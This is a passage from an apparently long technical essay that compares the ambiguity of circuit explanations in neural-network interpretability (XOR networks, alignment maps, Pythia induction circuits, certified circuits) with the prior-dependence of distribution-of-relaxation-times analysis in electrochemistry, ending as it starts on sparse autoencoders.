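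Another XOR network of the same size shows where such numbers come from. It has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and one of these circuits has 24. Two neurons in this circuit's first layer, P and Q, each have three levels of activation: low when both inputs are 1, medium when one is, and high when neither is. To interpret either neuron as a logic gate, we have to divide this range in two. A dividing line below the medium level makes the neuron a NAND gate, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. A line above the medium level makes it a NOR gate, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The circuit needs one gate of each kind. In 12 of the 24 interpretations P is the NAND gate and Q is the NOR gate, and in the other 12 they are reversed.

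This ambiguity depends partly on requiring each neuron to represent a 0 or a 1. If P and Q could each represent the number of inputs that are 1, nobody would have to choose which is NAND and which is NOR.

Patching also seems to narrow the choice. The researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR on this whole network and found 12 perfect placements, spread across four of the formulas. In all 12, Q separates "both inputs are 1" from the other cases and P does not. Half of the 24 interpretations reverse these roles. The comparison is only suggestive, because the interpretations concern one circuit in isolation and the placements concern the whole network.

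The four formulas are also closely related. One amounts to "at least one input is 1, but not both", and another to "it is false that both or neither are 1". These are the same rule in different words, and their placements use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas add a redundant step. But placement is still ambiguous, because either of two neurons can hold the value of "at least one input is 1". More than one explanation therefore passes the tests, but the large totals overstate how many are substantially different.

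The neural circuits are also equivalent in a weaker sense than the series, ladder and parallel forms, which have the same impedance at every frequency. Two perfect neural circuits need only give the same yes-or-no answer for each of four input combinations, and the underlying numbers may differ.

### Larger networks and harder tasks

The counts grow quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on single logic gates and varied the width of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. The interpretation counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that exclude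 more than 30 percent of the network.

A network that has more to learn may allow fewer alternatives. When the researchers trained networks of width three on several gates at once, the counts fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A language model learns far more than one gate, so the problem may be less severe there than in the single-gate networks. But a language model also has far more components, which could have the opposite effect.

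Changes to training had mixed effects. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They could not enumerate all its circuits, but its last few layers, which are only three neurons wide, contain 3,209 valid ones. Any of these can continue any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits if the earlier layers contain at least one. (The earlier layers taken whole would qualify, though not as a sparse circuit.)

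Choosing the sparsest neural circuit is similar to choosing the equivalent circuit with the fewest elements, as electrochemists do. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

In larger networks, a concept seldom corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers looking for an algorithm often use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activation into an equally long list of new numbers. They patch some of these numbers and convert the list back into an activation. The map is usually linear, so each new number measures the activation along one direction. Researchers train the map to maximize interchange intervention accuracy.

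Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map may be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
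- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's intermediate values.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a different activation, so the activation determines the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm on it, and write the algorithm's intermediate values into the new list. After the researcher patches some of these values, the reverse map can convert the list into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map computes the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce the output.

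Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. They therefore trained maps themselves. In one task, models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, had to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was 100 percent even in untrained models with random weights.

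Linear maps better distinguished models that had learned the task from models that had not. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most flexible map scored close to 100 percent throughout, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

The flexible map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so testing a map on new kinds of input can expose some false alignments. In experiments with a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50 percent under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small.

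These results show how much the test depends on the restriction to linear maps, which is an assumption about how networks store information. A high score does not confirm that assumption. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because their scores follow learning more closely, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Non-uniqueness gets much worse without the restriction, but the restriction does not always prevent it, since the XOR network had several explanations even though no alignment map was used.

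### Different circuits in the same language model

Nobody can list every neural circuit in a language model, so researchers use a search program that returns one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a search repeatedly on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and compared the results.

The task was to copy a word by induction, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The researchers used real words in random order and varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and drew three independent samples of sequences for each of these five conditions. With five models, this gave 75 circuits.

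The search program, ACDC, starts with the full network and considers its connections, or edges, one at a time. It replaces each edge's value with the value from a corrupted sequence, which has random words instead of the repeated ones, and removes the edge if the model's prediction barely changes. The researchers measure the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the total number in both, counting shared edges once. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each, with 600 in common, have an overlap of 600/1,400, or 0.43.

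Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. The difference was small but statistically reliable, ranging from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

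The functional tests give little support to this conclusion. The researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency (the ratio of the two gains) of 97 percent. This ratio should be much lower if the edges carried out a computation specific to one band.

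| Model | Overlap between bands | Circuit accuracy kept by the universal core | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits in larger models tend to be less alike, but their edges transfer at least as well as those in smaller models. In the largest model, the universal core performs poorly on its own, but a less strict core, made up of the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions, does not. In the four larger models, this less strict core closes at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuits. The universal core also contains a disproportionate share of the attention heads that carry out induction.

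In another test, which did not depend on the discovered circuits, the researchers took the full model's activation at the final position for one sequence and patched it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched activation at least 94 percent of the time, with almost no difference between pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands.

However, the circuits are not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92 percent accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72 percent on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a smaller replication, where the models chose between "is" and "are", the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which suggests that it is not a general effect of word frequency.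 The added edges in that replication also transferred well, with efficiencies of 94 to 99 percent.

### Scoring components or connections

The number of circuits that seem to work depends on what researchers leave intact when they test each one. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 200 later components, and the search program keeps three of these connections in the circuit. Edge-level scoring leaves only those three intact and patches the other 197. Source-level scoring leaves all 200 intact, because the circuit includes at least one connection from that head.

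In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, the universal core's accuracy was about 12 percent when scored at the edge level and about 97 percent at the source level, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model the gap was 22 points. They write that most studies of neural circuits score components rather than individual connections. A circuit scored this way may seem faithful because of connections it leaves out. Source-level scoring also cannot distinguish circuits that have the same source components but different edges, so it hides much of the multiplicity.

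### A task with two real mechanisms

Finding no difference in mechanism would mean little if the functional tests were too weak to detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task meant to require two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt signals whether a small language model should copy a token from the prompt, as before, or ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. They trained ten models, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on other components.

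On these six models, the same procedure separated the two mechanisms. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21. Edges from one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule, with a transfer efficiency of −6 percent.

The procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms when the difference is this large, but it could miss subtler differences. On the copying task, edges helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated edges to zero instead of patching them, but that is weak evidence because the accuracy of the larger models then fell almost to zero. The study did not look for differences at particular positions in the text or in features within a component.

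### Sampling noise and exact multiplicity

Part of the variation among the Pythia circuits is sampling noise. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three searches for the same band. Yet a circuit found with one sample worked as well on another sample's sequences as on those it came from. This suggests that several sets of edges can produce the behaviour, and that chance differences in the sample affect which one the program returns. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider both conclusions well supported. They leave open whether the model has several independent ways of reaching the answer, since only ablating several circuits together would show this.

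*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) draws the same distinction in general terms. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, whereas instability may come from small samples or rough approximations. The XOR counts and the theorem on alignment maps concern non-identifiability. More data would not reduce the XOR counts, because the search already covers every combination of inputs. Instability under resampling is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it.

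In their own experiments, they measured instability using EAP-IG, a fast method that estimates the effect of patching each edge from the model's gradients (the sensitivity of its output to small changes) instead of patching the edges one by one. They tested three tasks in GPT-2 small, an older language model, and in two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. When they drew 100 new samples with replacement from the same examples, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated examples and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing seems to disturb the circuits less than resampling does, but the averages are not fully comparable because the researchers paraphrased prompts for only two of the three tasks.

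Gradient estimates cause only part of the instability. When the researchers patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, the effect of an edge still varied from input to input, with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A search program averages these scores and keeps the edges above a threshold, so a small change in the scores can add or remove many edges.

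The choice of settings matters even more. In one Llama model, two versions of the method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for a task about comparing years, and the circuits shared only three edges. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of inputs, so neither was clearly better. On a task about completing sentences with the right name, circuits of six and nine edges shared only one. But these circuits disagreed with the full model on at least about 69 percent of inputs, so both are poor explanations, and their small overlap is little evidence on whether several good explanations exist.

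Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap under resampling, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own average of 0.56 is well below that threshold.

### Stable circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the instability. They run a search program 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the data, and keep only the components that it selects almost every time. In their image experiments, each run leaves out every picture with probability 0.6, and a component has to appear in more than 95 percent of runs. From these two numbers they derive a guarantee that the chosen components would stay the same if someone changed up to r examples, where

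r = log(1.5 − 0.95) / log(0.6) = 1.17, rounded down to 1.

With 99.9 percent confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one picture would leave the circuit unchanged. Other settings give stronger guarantees, but each run then uses less data.

Certified circuits are smaller than ordinary ones and often score higher. In an image classifier, a certified circuit with about a third of the components recognised its class in 95 percent of pictures on average, while an ordinary circuit needed 70 percent of the components to reach 83 percent. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for the year-comparison task had 75 percent fewer edges than ordinary ones and were equally accurate.

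However, a high score in the image experiments does not show that a circuit is faithful to the network. On one set of unusually difficult pictures, the full classifier was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent, so the circuits were not reproducing the network's behaviour on most of these pictures. Each circuit is also tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100 percent.

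Stability also does not imply uniqueness. A program that always returned the same one of the 85 XOR circuits would be stable, even though the other 84 also compute XOR. Voting can even hide alternatives. If two sets of components could do the same job and each appeared in half of the runs, neither would reach the 95 percent threshold, so the certified circuit would omit both.

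## How prior assumptions decide a distribution of relaxation times

Electrochemists can avoid guessing a circuit by calculating a distribution of relaxation times (DRT), which describes an impedance as a continuous spread of resistor-capacitor pairs over time constants. Because nobody has to choose the number of pairs beforehand, Hahn, Schindler and colleagues (2019) call the method "model-free" in *Optimized Process Parameters for a Reproducible Distribution of Relaxation Times Analysis*. But the calculation still requires assumptions, which can determine how many peaks the result has.

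### The DRT integral

The impedance of several resistor-capacitor pairs in series is a sum of terms of the form R/(1 + jωτ). The DRT turns this sum into an integral:

Z(ω) = R₀ + ∫ γ(ln τ) / (1 + jωτ) d ln τ.

R₀ is the resistance that remains at the highest frequencies, and γ is the resistance per unit of ln τ, so the area under γ between two time constants is the total resistance of the pairs in that range. An ideal pair produces an infinitely narrow spike at its time constant, while a pair with a constant phase element in place of the capacitor produces a broad hump. Electrochemists usually interpret each peak as a process, with the peak's position giving the timescale and its area giving the resistance.

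Perfect data would determine the DRT, γ, uniquely. *Inversion of Electrochemical Immittance Spectra based on the Mellin Transform* (Allagui, Majzoub and Elwakil, 2026) derives an exact formula for it. On noise-free artificial data from a constant phase element, their program recovered the DRT with relative errors of about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁴. *Comparison of methods for estimating continuous distributions of relaxation times* (Tuncer and Macdonald) reports that two very different methods agreed closely with the true distribution when given artificial data accurate to eight significant figures. The DRT is thus structurally identifiable, unlike the choice between the series, ladder and parallel forms, but its practical identifiability is poor because real data are never this accurate.

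### Why many distributions fit the same data

Each resistor-capacitor pair affects the impedance over a wide range of frequencies. At ten times its peak frequency, or a tenth of it, a pair still contributes a fifth of its maximum to the out-of-phase part. The impedance at any one frequency is therefore a kind of average of γ over a couple of decades (factors of ten) in τ, which removes fine detail.

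Suppose γ is 100 ohms at every time constant over many decades. Away from the ends of this range, the out-of-phase part of the impedance is 157 ohms at every frequency. If γ instead follows a sine wave between 0 and 200 ohms, so that it consists entirely of peaks, the change in impedance depends on how closely the peaks are spaced.

| Peaks per decade of τ | Largest change in the out-of-phase part (ohms) |
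|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.00001 |

The impedance of a DRT with two tall peaks in every decade thus differs by only 0.04 percent from that of a flat one. For comparison, *How the distribution of relaxation times enhances complex equivalent circuit models* (Dierickx, Weber and Ivers-Tiffée, 2020) presents two fuel-cell spectra as examples of high quality because their errors in a consistency test stay below 0.5 percent.

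Calculating the distribution from the measurements magnifies errors by the same factors. An exact inversion turns a 0.1 ohm measurement error that follows the pattern for two peaks per decade into a false ripple of 168 ohms. For four peaks per decade, it would be almost 900,000 ohms. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because tiny changes in the data can change the answer enormously.

A computer replaces the continuous range of time constants with a grid of values τₖ. With R₀ subtracted, the integral becomes a matrix equation, Z = Aγ. The entry of A for measured frequency i and time constant k is the grid step in ln τ divided by 1 + jωᵢτₖ. A matrix's condition number is the largest factor by which solving such an equation can magnify a relative error. Hahn and colleagues calculated condition numbers above 10¹⁹ for grids of 100 to 500 time constants. Since ordinary computer arithmetic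 carries about 16 digits, even rounding errors could ruin the solution.

### A penalty is a prior

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the fit. The program looks for the γ that minimises

‖Z − Aγ‖² + λ‖Lγ‖².

The first term is the squared misfit to the data. The matrix L determines what the penalty discourages. If L is the identity matrix, the penalty grows with the size of γ. If L takes the differences between neighbouring values, the penalty grows with the slope, and if L takes differences twice, it grows with the curvature. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is known as Tikhonov regularisation or ridge regression. Most programs also require γ to be zero or positive.

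The same formula follows from probability theory. Suppose the measurement errors are independent and Gaussian, with variance σ². Suppose also that, before seeing the data, the analyst expects each entry of Lγ to be Gaussian with mean zero and variance s². By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a particular γ given the data is proportional to

exp(−‖Z − Aγ‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖Lγ‖² / 2s²).

The most probable γ makes this product as large as possible, which is the same as making its negative logarithm as small as possible. Multiplying that logarithm by 2σ² gives

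‖Z − Aγ‖² + (σ²/s²)‖Lγ‖².

This is the penalised fit with λ = σ²/s². For example, if the noise is about 1 ohm and the analyst expects neighbouring values of γ to differ by about 10 ohms, λ should be 0.01. Someone who picks λ because the resulting curve looks sensible has still assumed a value for this ratio. (Requiring γ to be non-negative removes the part of the Gaussian prior below zero.)

Suppose the program uses the penalty on the size of γ and fits only the out-of-phase part of the impedance on a fine grid. Ignoring the ends of the range, the fit keeps a fraction a²/(a² + λ) of each ripple in the table, where a is the factor by which the integral shrinks that ripple. The value of a is 0.043 for the ripple with one peak per decade and 0.0006 for the ripple with two. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the fit keeps 95 percent of the first ripple and 0.35 percent of the second. The second ripple disappears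 because the prior favours values near zero wherever the data only weakly constrain γ, not because the data rule it out.

### One answer for each penalty

For a fixed λ, this problem normally has a single minimum. Both terms are sums of squares, so each is shaped like a bowl or a trough, and their sum is a bowl with one lowest point unless some change in γ leaves both terms unaffected. Requiring γ to be non-negative adds no other minima. A correctly working program therefore reaches the same DRT from any starting point.

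This makes the result repeatable, but repeatability is not evidence that the result is true. The minimum depends on both the data and the penalty, so another value of λ would give a different, equally repeatable DRT. The repeatable fit of the ladder form had the same weakness.

In practice, the result may not even be repeatable. Hahn and colleagues gave two solvers the same artificial spectrum and the same λ. The peaks differed in height and width, and only one solver produced a small extra peak at short time constants. They suggest that the solvers may have minimised slightly different functions or handled the non-negativity requirement differently. These explanations are more plausible than their other suggestion, that the solvers stopped at different local minima, because the problem they wrote down has only one minimum. Both solvers gave a total resistance of 12.1 milliohms, very close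 to the true 12, so the total was much more robust than the peaks.

### Merged, false and extra peaks

Dierickx and colleagues tested how finely a DRT can separate two processes by simulating two ideal resistor-capacitor pairs with equal resistances but time constants that differed by a factor of two. Even without noise, the two peaks were clearly separate only when λ was 10⁻⁸ or less.

Such a weak penalty is of little use with noisy data. Dierickx and colleagues simulated three pairs and added noise with about a tenth of the signal's amplitude. When the time constants were a factor of ten apart, the DRT looked much the same as without noise, although they warn that noisy points can always add extra peaks. When the time constants of two pairs were only a factor of two apart, the noise merged their peaks, and false ones appeared at high frequencies. The pairs in the three-circuit example,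 at 1 and 3 milliseconds, are a factor of three apart, which is between these cases.

A single bad measurement can also distort the distribution. In another of their simulations, one wrong value at 50 hertz noticeably changed the size and position of the nearby peaks, and deleting that value restored them. The effect was weaker when the nearest peak was farther away.

Extra peaks can appear even in perfect data, because some single processes do not behave like a single resistor-capacitor pair. Diffusion over a limited distance is an important example. Electrochemists describe it with a finite-length Warburg element, whose impedance is R tanh(√(jωτ₀))/√(jωτ₀). Its exact DRT is an endless series of spikes, at time constants

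τᵢ = τ₀ / (π²(i − ½)²), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

With R = 100 ohms and τ₀ = 1 second, the largest spike has 81 ohms at 0.41 seconds. The next two have 9 ohms at 0.045 seconds and 3.2 ohms at 0.016 seconds. An analyst who counted each peak as a separate process would find at least three processes when there is only one. A strong penalty hides some of the smaller peaks, so the count also depends on λ.

Hahn and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial lithium-ion battery. They attributed the three small peaks next to the main diffusion peak to diffusion as well. The formula fitted only roughly, because the four peaks gave values of τ₀ that differed by up to a factor of eight. They blamed the mismatch on non-ideal diffusion, the overlap of the battery's two electrodes, and the regularisation.

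The Gerischer element, with impedance R/√(1 + jωτ_G), causes a different problem because its DRT has a long tail that can hide smaller processes in the same range. The exact DRT rises gradually up to τ_G and then drops to zero, with about a fifth of the resistance at time constants below a tenth of τ_G. Dierickx and colleagues use the element for a fuel-cell cathode in which oxygen reacts at the surface and diffuses through the material. They separate overlapping peaks by changing the gas composition.

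A DRT can also bring out real differences that are hard to see in the impedance. Dierickx and colleagues simulated two versions of a porous fuel-cell electrode, one with faster reactions and the other with better ion conduction. Their impedance curves were nearly alike, but their DRTs were clearly different. However, *A user’s guide to the distribution of relaxation times (DRT)* (Huang, 2025) lists the idea that the DRT improves resolution as a misconception. The DRT reduces the visual overlap between processes, but the resolution depends on the data, and magnifying a small difference helps only if it is larger than the noise.

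### Smoothness, sparsity, entropy and hierarchical priors

The penalties on size, slope and curvature are all smoothness priors in a broad sense, but they produce different DRTs. Hahn and colleagues compared them on an artificial spectrum with one sharp peak and one broad one. Replacing the size penalty with a slope penalty made the sharp peak lower and wider and the broad peak higher and narrower. The curvature penalty made both peaks lower and wider and produced stronger false oscillations at long time constants.

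A uniform smoothness prior works poorly for a cell with both sharp and broad peaks, because a λ large enough to suppress ripples in the flat regions also flattens the sharp peaks. Hierarchical Bayesian methods address this by letting the strength of the penalty vary with τ. Huang describes this as assuming that a DRT is "generally" smooth rather than "uniformly smooth".

*Analysis, Design, and Generalization of Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy (EIS) Inversion Algorithms* (Effendy, Song and Bazant, 2020) reviews one such method, in which the penalty on each step d between neighbouring values is ln(d² + ξ), where ξ is a small number. Suppose γ has to rise by 10 ohms over ten steps. A squared penalty totals 10 for ten steps of 1 ohm and 100 for a single jump of 10 ohms, so it favours the gradual rise. The logarithmic penalty with ξ = 0.01 totals 0.1 for the gradual rise and −36.8 for the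 single jump, because each of the nine flat steps contributes about −4.6, so it favours the jump. This prior can preserve a sharp peak, but it can also sharpen a rise that was gradual. And because the logarithm is not bowl-shaped, the fit is no longer guaranteed to have a single minimum.

Sparsity priors favour a DRT that is zero almost everywhere. (The penalty on a sparse autoencoder's strengths is also a sparsity prior.) *Distribution of Relaxation Times Analysis for Impedance Spectra Containing Resistive-Inductive Characteristics* (Plank, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025) includes a method with such a prior, which searches for isolated sharp peaks. This suits a cell that behaves like a few ideal pairs, but it may well split a broad hump into several spikes. The strength of the penalty is still a matter of judgement, and Plank and colleagues settled on about 3,000 by trial.

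Entropy priors favour the most even distribution that the data allow. The review *Distribution of relaxation times* (Wang, Wang and Ciucci, 2025) reports that these priors often suppress false peaks without widening the real ones as much as ridge regression does. However, they can take more computing, and few programs offer them. Suppressing false peaks is an improvement because they are a common problem, but a preference for evenness is still an assumption about the cell.

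Requiring γ to be non-negative is also a strong prior, since it rules out ripples that dip below zero. Hahn and colleagues justify it by arguing that negative contributions to the impedance are physically impossible. But Plank and colleagues point out that hydrogen fuel cells with polymer membranes often behave partly like inductors at low frequencies, which a non-negative DRT cannot reproduce. They therefore allow negative values, although these have no physical meaning in a distribution of resistance.

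Some programs replace the explicit penalty with a neural network, whose design then acts as the prior. Gorenc, Gradišar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed distribution of relaxation times estimation and latent-space condition monitoring*, trained a small network to turn impedance spectra into DRTs. They gave it no correct DRTs during training and judged its output only by how well it reproduced the impedance. One common design for the output layers produced regular oscillations that an analyst could mistake for processes, and a different design removed them.

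Gorenc and colleagues then compared three methods on 603 spectra from a fuel-cell stack that ran for 3,600 hours. All three showed the main process, between about 1 and 10 hertz. With Tikhonov regularisation, the DRT hardly changed during the experiment. With a neural network trained separately on each spectrum, a second, slower process gradually appeared, but the DRT also jumped at several points. Their own network, trained on all the spectra together, showed the slower process with smaller jumps. Whether the DRT shows a second process therefore depends on the method.

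They argue that because a shared network applies the same regularisation to every spectrum, differences between the DRTs reflect real changes in the cell. Using the same prior does remove one source of false differences, but the remaining differences may still be false, because the same prior can distort different spectra differently. They also cite the network's error of less than 1.1 percent in reproducing the impedance, but very different DRTs can fit the impedance that closely.

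Their test on artificial data is more informative because the correct answer was known. When the two processes had time constants a factor of 100 apart, the network found both but misplaced one by a factor of 1.7. When the time constants were a factor of ten apart, it placed both more accurately. However, every training spectrum for this test also came from two processes, so the test did not show how well the network would recognise one process or three.

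### Choosing the strength of the penalty

If λ = σ²/s², an analyst who knew the noise and had a well-founded expectation about γ could calculate it. The noise can be estimated from repeated measurements, but s is usually unknown, so researchers have devised several ways to choose λ from the data. Hahn and colleagues tried three:

- The discrepancy method calculates one DRT from the real parts of the impedance and another from the imaginary parts, and chooses the λ for which they agree best.
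- Cross-validation uses the DRT from the real parts to predict the imaginary parts, and the reverse, and chooses the λ with the best predictions.
- The L-curve method plots the size of the DRT against the misfit for many values of λ. The curve is roughly L-shaped, and the method takes the λ at the corner.

For one artificial spectrum, these methods gave λ values of 0.13, less than 0.00001 and 0.0006, which differ by a factor of more than 10,000. (Hahn and colleagues put λ inside the square, so their values correspond to the square roots of the λ used above.) Hahn and colleagues rejected the two smaller values because false oscillations already appeared at 0.01. They could recognise the oscillations as false only because they had chosen the circuit themselves. When they made the broad peak sharp, the discrepancy method gave a value of 2, which smoothed the DRT too much.

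They eventually chose values between 0.1 and 0.2 by checking how closely the DRT reproduced the spectrum, and they say other data may need different values. Misfit can set an upper limit on λ, because the fit visibly worsens when the penalty is too strong, but it can't set a lower one. For one of the fuel-cell spectra from Dierickx and colleagues, every λ of 0.01 or less fitted equally well, while the number of peaks kept growing as λ decreased.

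Later comparisons are more favourable to automatic methods. *Selecting the Regularization Parameter in the Distribution of Relaxation Times* (2022) compared five kinds of cross-validation and the L-curve on artificial spectra. Generalised cross-validation and a modified version of it gave the most accurate values of λ. Hahn and colleagues used a different kind of cross-validation, so the two results do not conflict. A hierarchical Bayesian method did better than ridge regression, even when ridge regression used its best λ, but the Bayesian method still needs cross-validation to supply a starting value.

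A method that performs best on artificial spectra suits the circuits in the test, but how well it suits a particular battery depends on how closely the battery resembles those circuits. Wang and colleagues conclude that the common methods are practical but not universally optimal. The exact formula of Allagui and colleagues also needed a penalty once there was noise. For the constant phase element, they raised λ from 10⁻⁴ at 0.1 percent noise to 0.3 at 5 percent. The errors in the DRT stayed below the noise level, but they had chosen each λ to minimise the difference from the correct DRT, which nobody can do with a real cell.

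Bayesian methods can report a range of plausible DRTs instead of a single curve. Wang and colleagues see this as a major advance, partly because the range widens as the noise grows. A range represents the uncertainty better than a single curve does, but it still depends on the prior. For the ripple with two peaks per decade and λ = 10⁻⁴, the data reduce the prior uncertainty by only 0.2 percent, so the width of the range for such details is almost entirely assumed.

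The mathematician Martin Hanke, whom Dierickx and colleagues quote, wrote that black-box procedures for choosing λ "most likely will never exist". Dierickx and colleagues agree that no value of λ is valid for every system, and they warn that automatic methods may give users a false sense of security. By contrast, *Advancing electrochemical impedance analysis through innovations*, a 2024 review, recommends that software aim for "one-click, fully automated DRT analysis". Software can choose λ by a fixed rule, which makes results easier to reproduce and compare. But better software can't settle Hanke's doubt about whether any such rule chooses well for every cell, because the missing information is about the cell.

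### Is the DRT model-free?

Hahn and colleagues call the DRT model-free because the analyst does not have to assume a number of processes or a physical mechanism. Tuncer and Macdonald wrote that "no a priori assumptions are needed", and Wang and colleagues describe the DRT as "agnostic to circuit topology". In *The utility and limitations of distribution of relaxation times (DRT) methods*, Orazem and Ulgut (2025) argue instead that the DRT assumes a specific model, so its time constants need not match those of the physical system.

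In the three-circuit example, the series, ladder and parallel forms have the same impedance, so they also have the same exact DRT, with one spike of 100 ohms at 1 millisecond and another at 3 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues are right in the sense that the DRT does not depend on which of these circuits is inside the cell, but this also means we can't use it to tell them apart.

If the cell's true circuit is the ladder, none of the ladder's resistances appears in the DRT. An analyst who takes the two spikes as two processes of 100 ohms each has assumed the series form, because the spikes correspond to separate parts of the circuit only in that form.

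Wang and colleagues object that the DRT is more than a sum of resistor-capacitor pairs, because it is a mathematical transform between frequencies and time constants. As a transform, it rewrites the impedance and implies nothing about the cell's structure. Most people, however, use the DRT to identify peaks with processes, and doing so turns the series chain into an assumption about the cell. Dierickx and colleagues draw this distinction when they describe the calculated DRT as an equivalent circuit of about 100 resistor-capacitor pairs in series but say that the individual pairs do not describe individual processes.

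Other transforms assume other circuits. The distribution of capacitive times, one of the transforms Allagui and colleagues treat, describes a cell as many parallel branches, each with a resistor and a capacitor in series. This corresponds to the parallel form in the three-circuit example. If we set aside the 200-ohm resistor and the 7.5-microfarad capacitor directly across the terminals, only one branch remains, with 800 ohms and 2.5 microfarads, so the distribution has a single spike at 2 milliseconds. The same impedance therefore has two peaks in its distribution of relaxation times but one in its distribution of capacitive times, even without noise or regularisation.

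Effendy and colleagues suggest preferring the description with the simpler distribution, because the right model should need less complexity. Here that would favour the single spike. But two real pairs in series would also produce that spike, so its simplicity is not evidence that the cell is built in parallel. Effendy and colleagues give a better reason for choosing a description in the case of a battery electrode made of silicon nanowires. Lithium diffuses into each wire separately, so researchers used a distribution of diffusion times with the wires in parallel. This gave them a distribution of wire radii, which they could compare with electron microscope images.

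Even ordinary DRT analysis often needs an equivalent circuit. The standard integral can't describe a battery whose impedance keeps growing towards low frequencies, so Hahn and colleagues offer two procedures. One is to fit an equivalent circuit first and subtract the parts that don't behave like resistor-capacitor pairs. They acknowledge that this seems to conflict with DRT's advantage of needing no prior knowledge, and they warn that an inaccurate fit creates peaks with no physical meaning. The other is to cut off the inductive part of the data and subtract a resistance. This avoids choosing a circuit, but in their battery example they also had to extend the time constants three decades beyond the measured range to accommodate the diffusion.

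## How prior assumptions decide a set of sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is also a penalised fit, so its features depend on the researcher's assumptions as well as on the network. The penalty works much like the one in a DRT fit. But an SAE has to learn its building blocks instead of starting with them as a DRT program does, which makes the ambiguity worse but easier to notice.

### The objective as a prior

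If the dictionary's directions are the columns of a matrix D, the approximation ĥ equals Dz, and the training objective is the average of

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

This objective assumes that features add linearly, that few are active at once, and that the dictionary has the size the researcher chose. Most SAEs also require the strengths in z to be zero or positive and each direction to have length one. Without the length rule, training could make the penalty tiny by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

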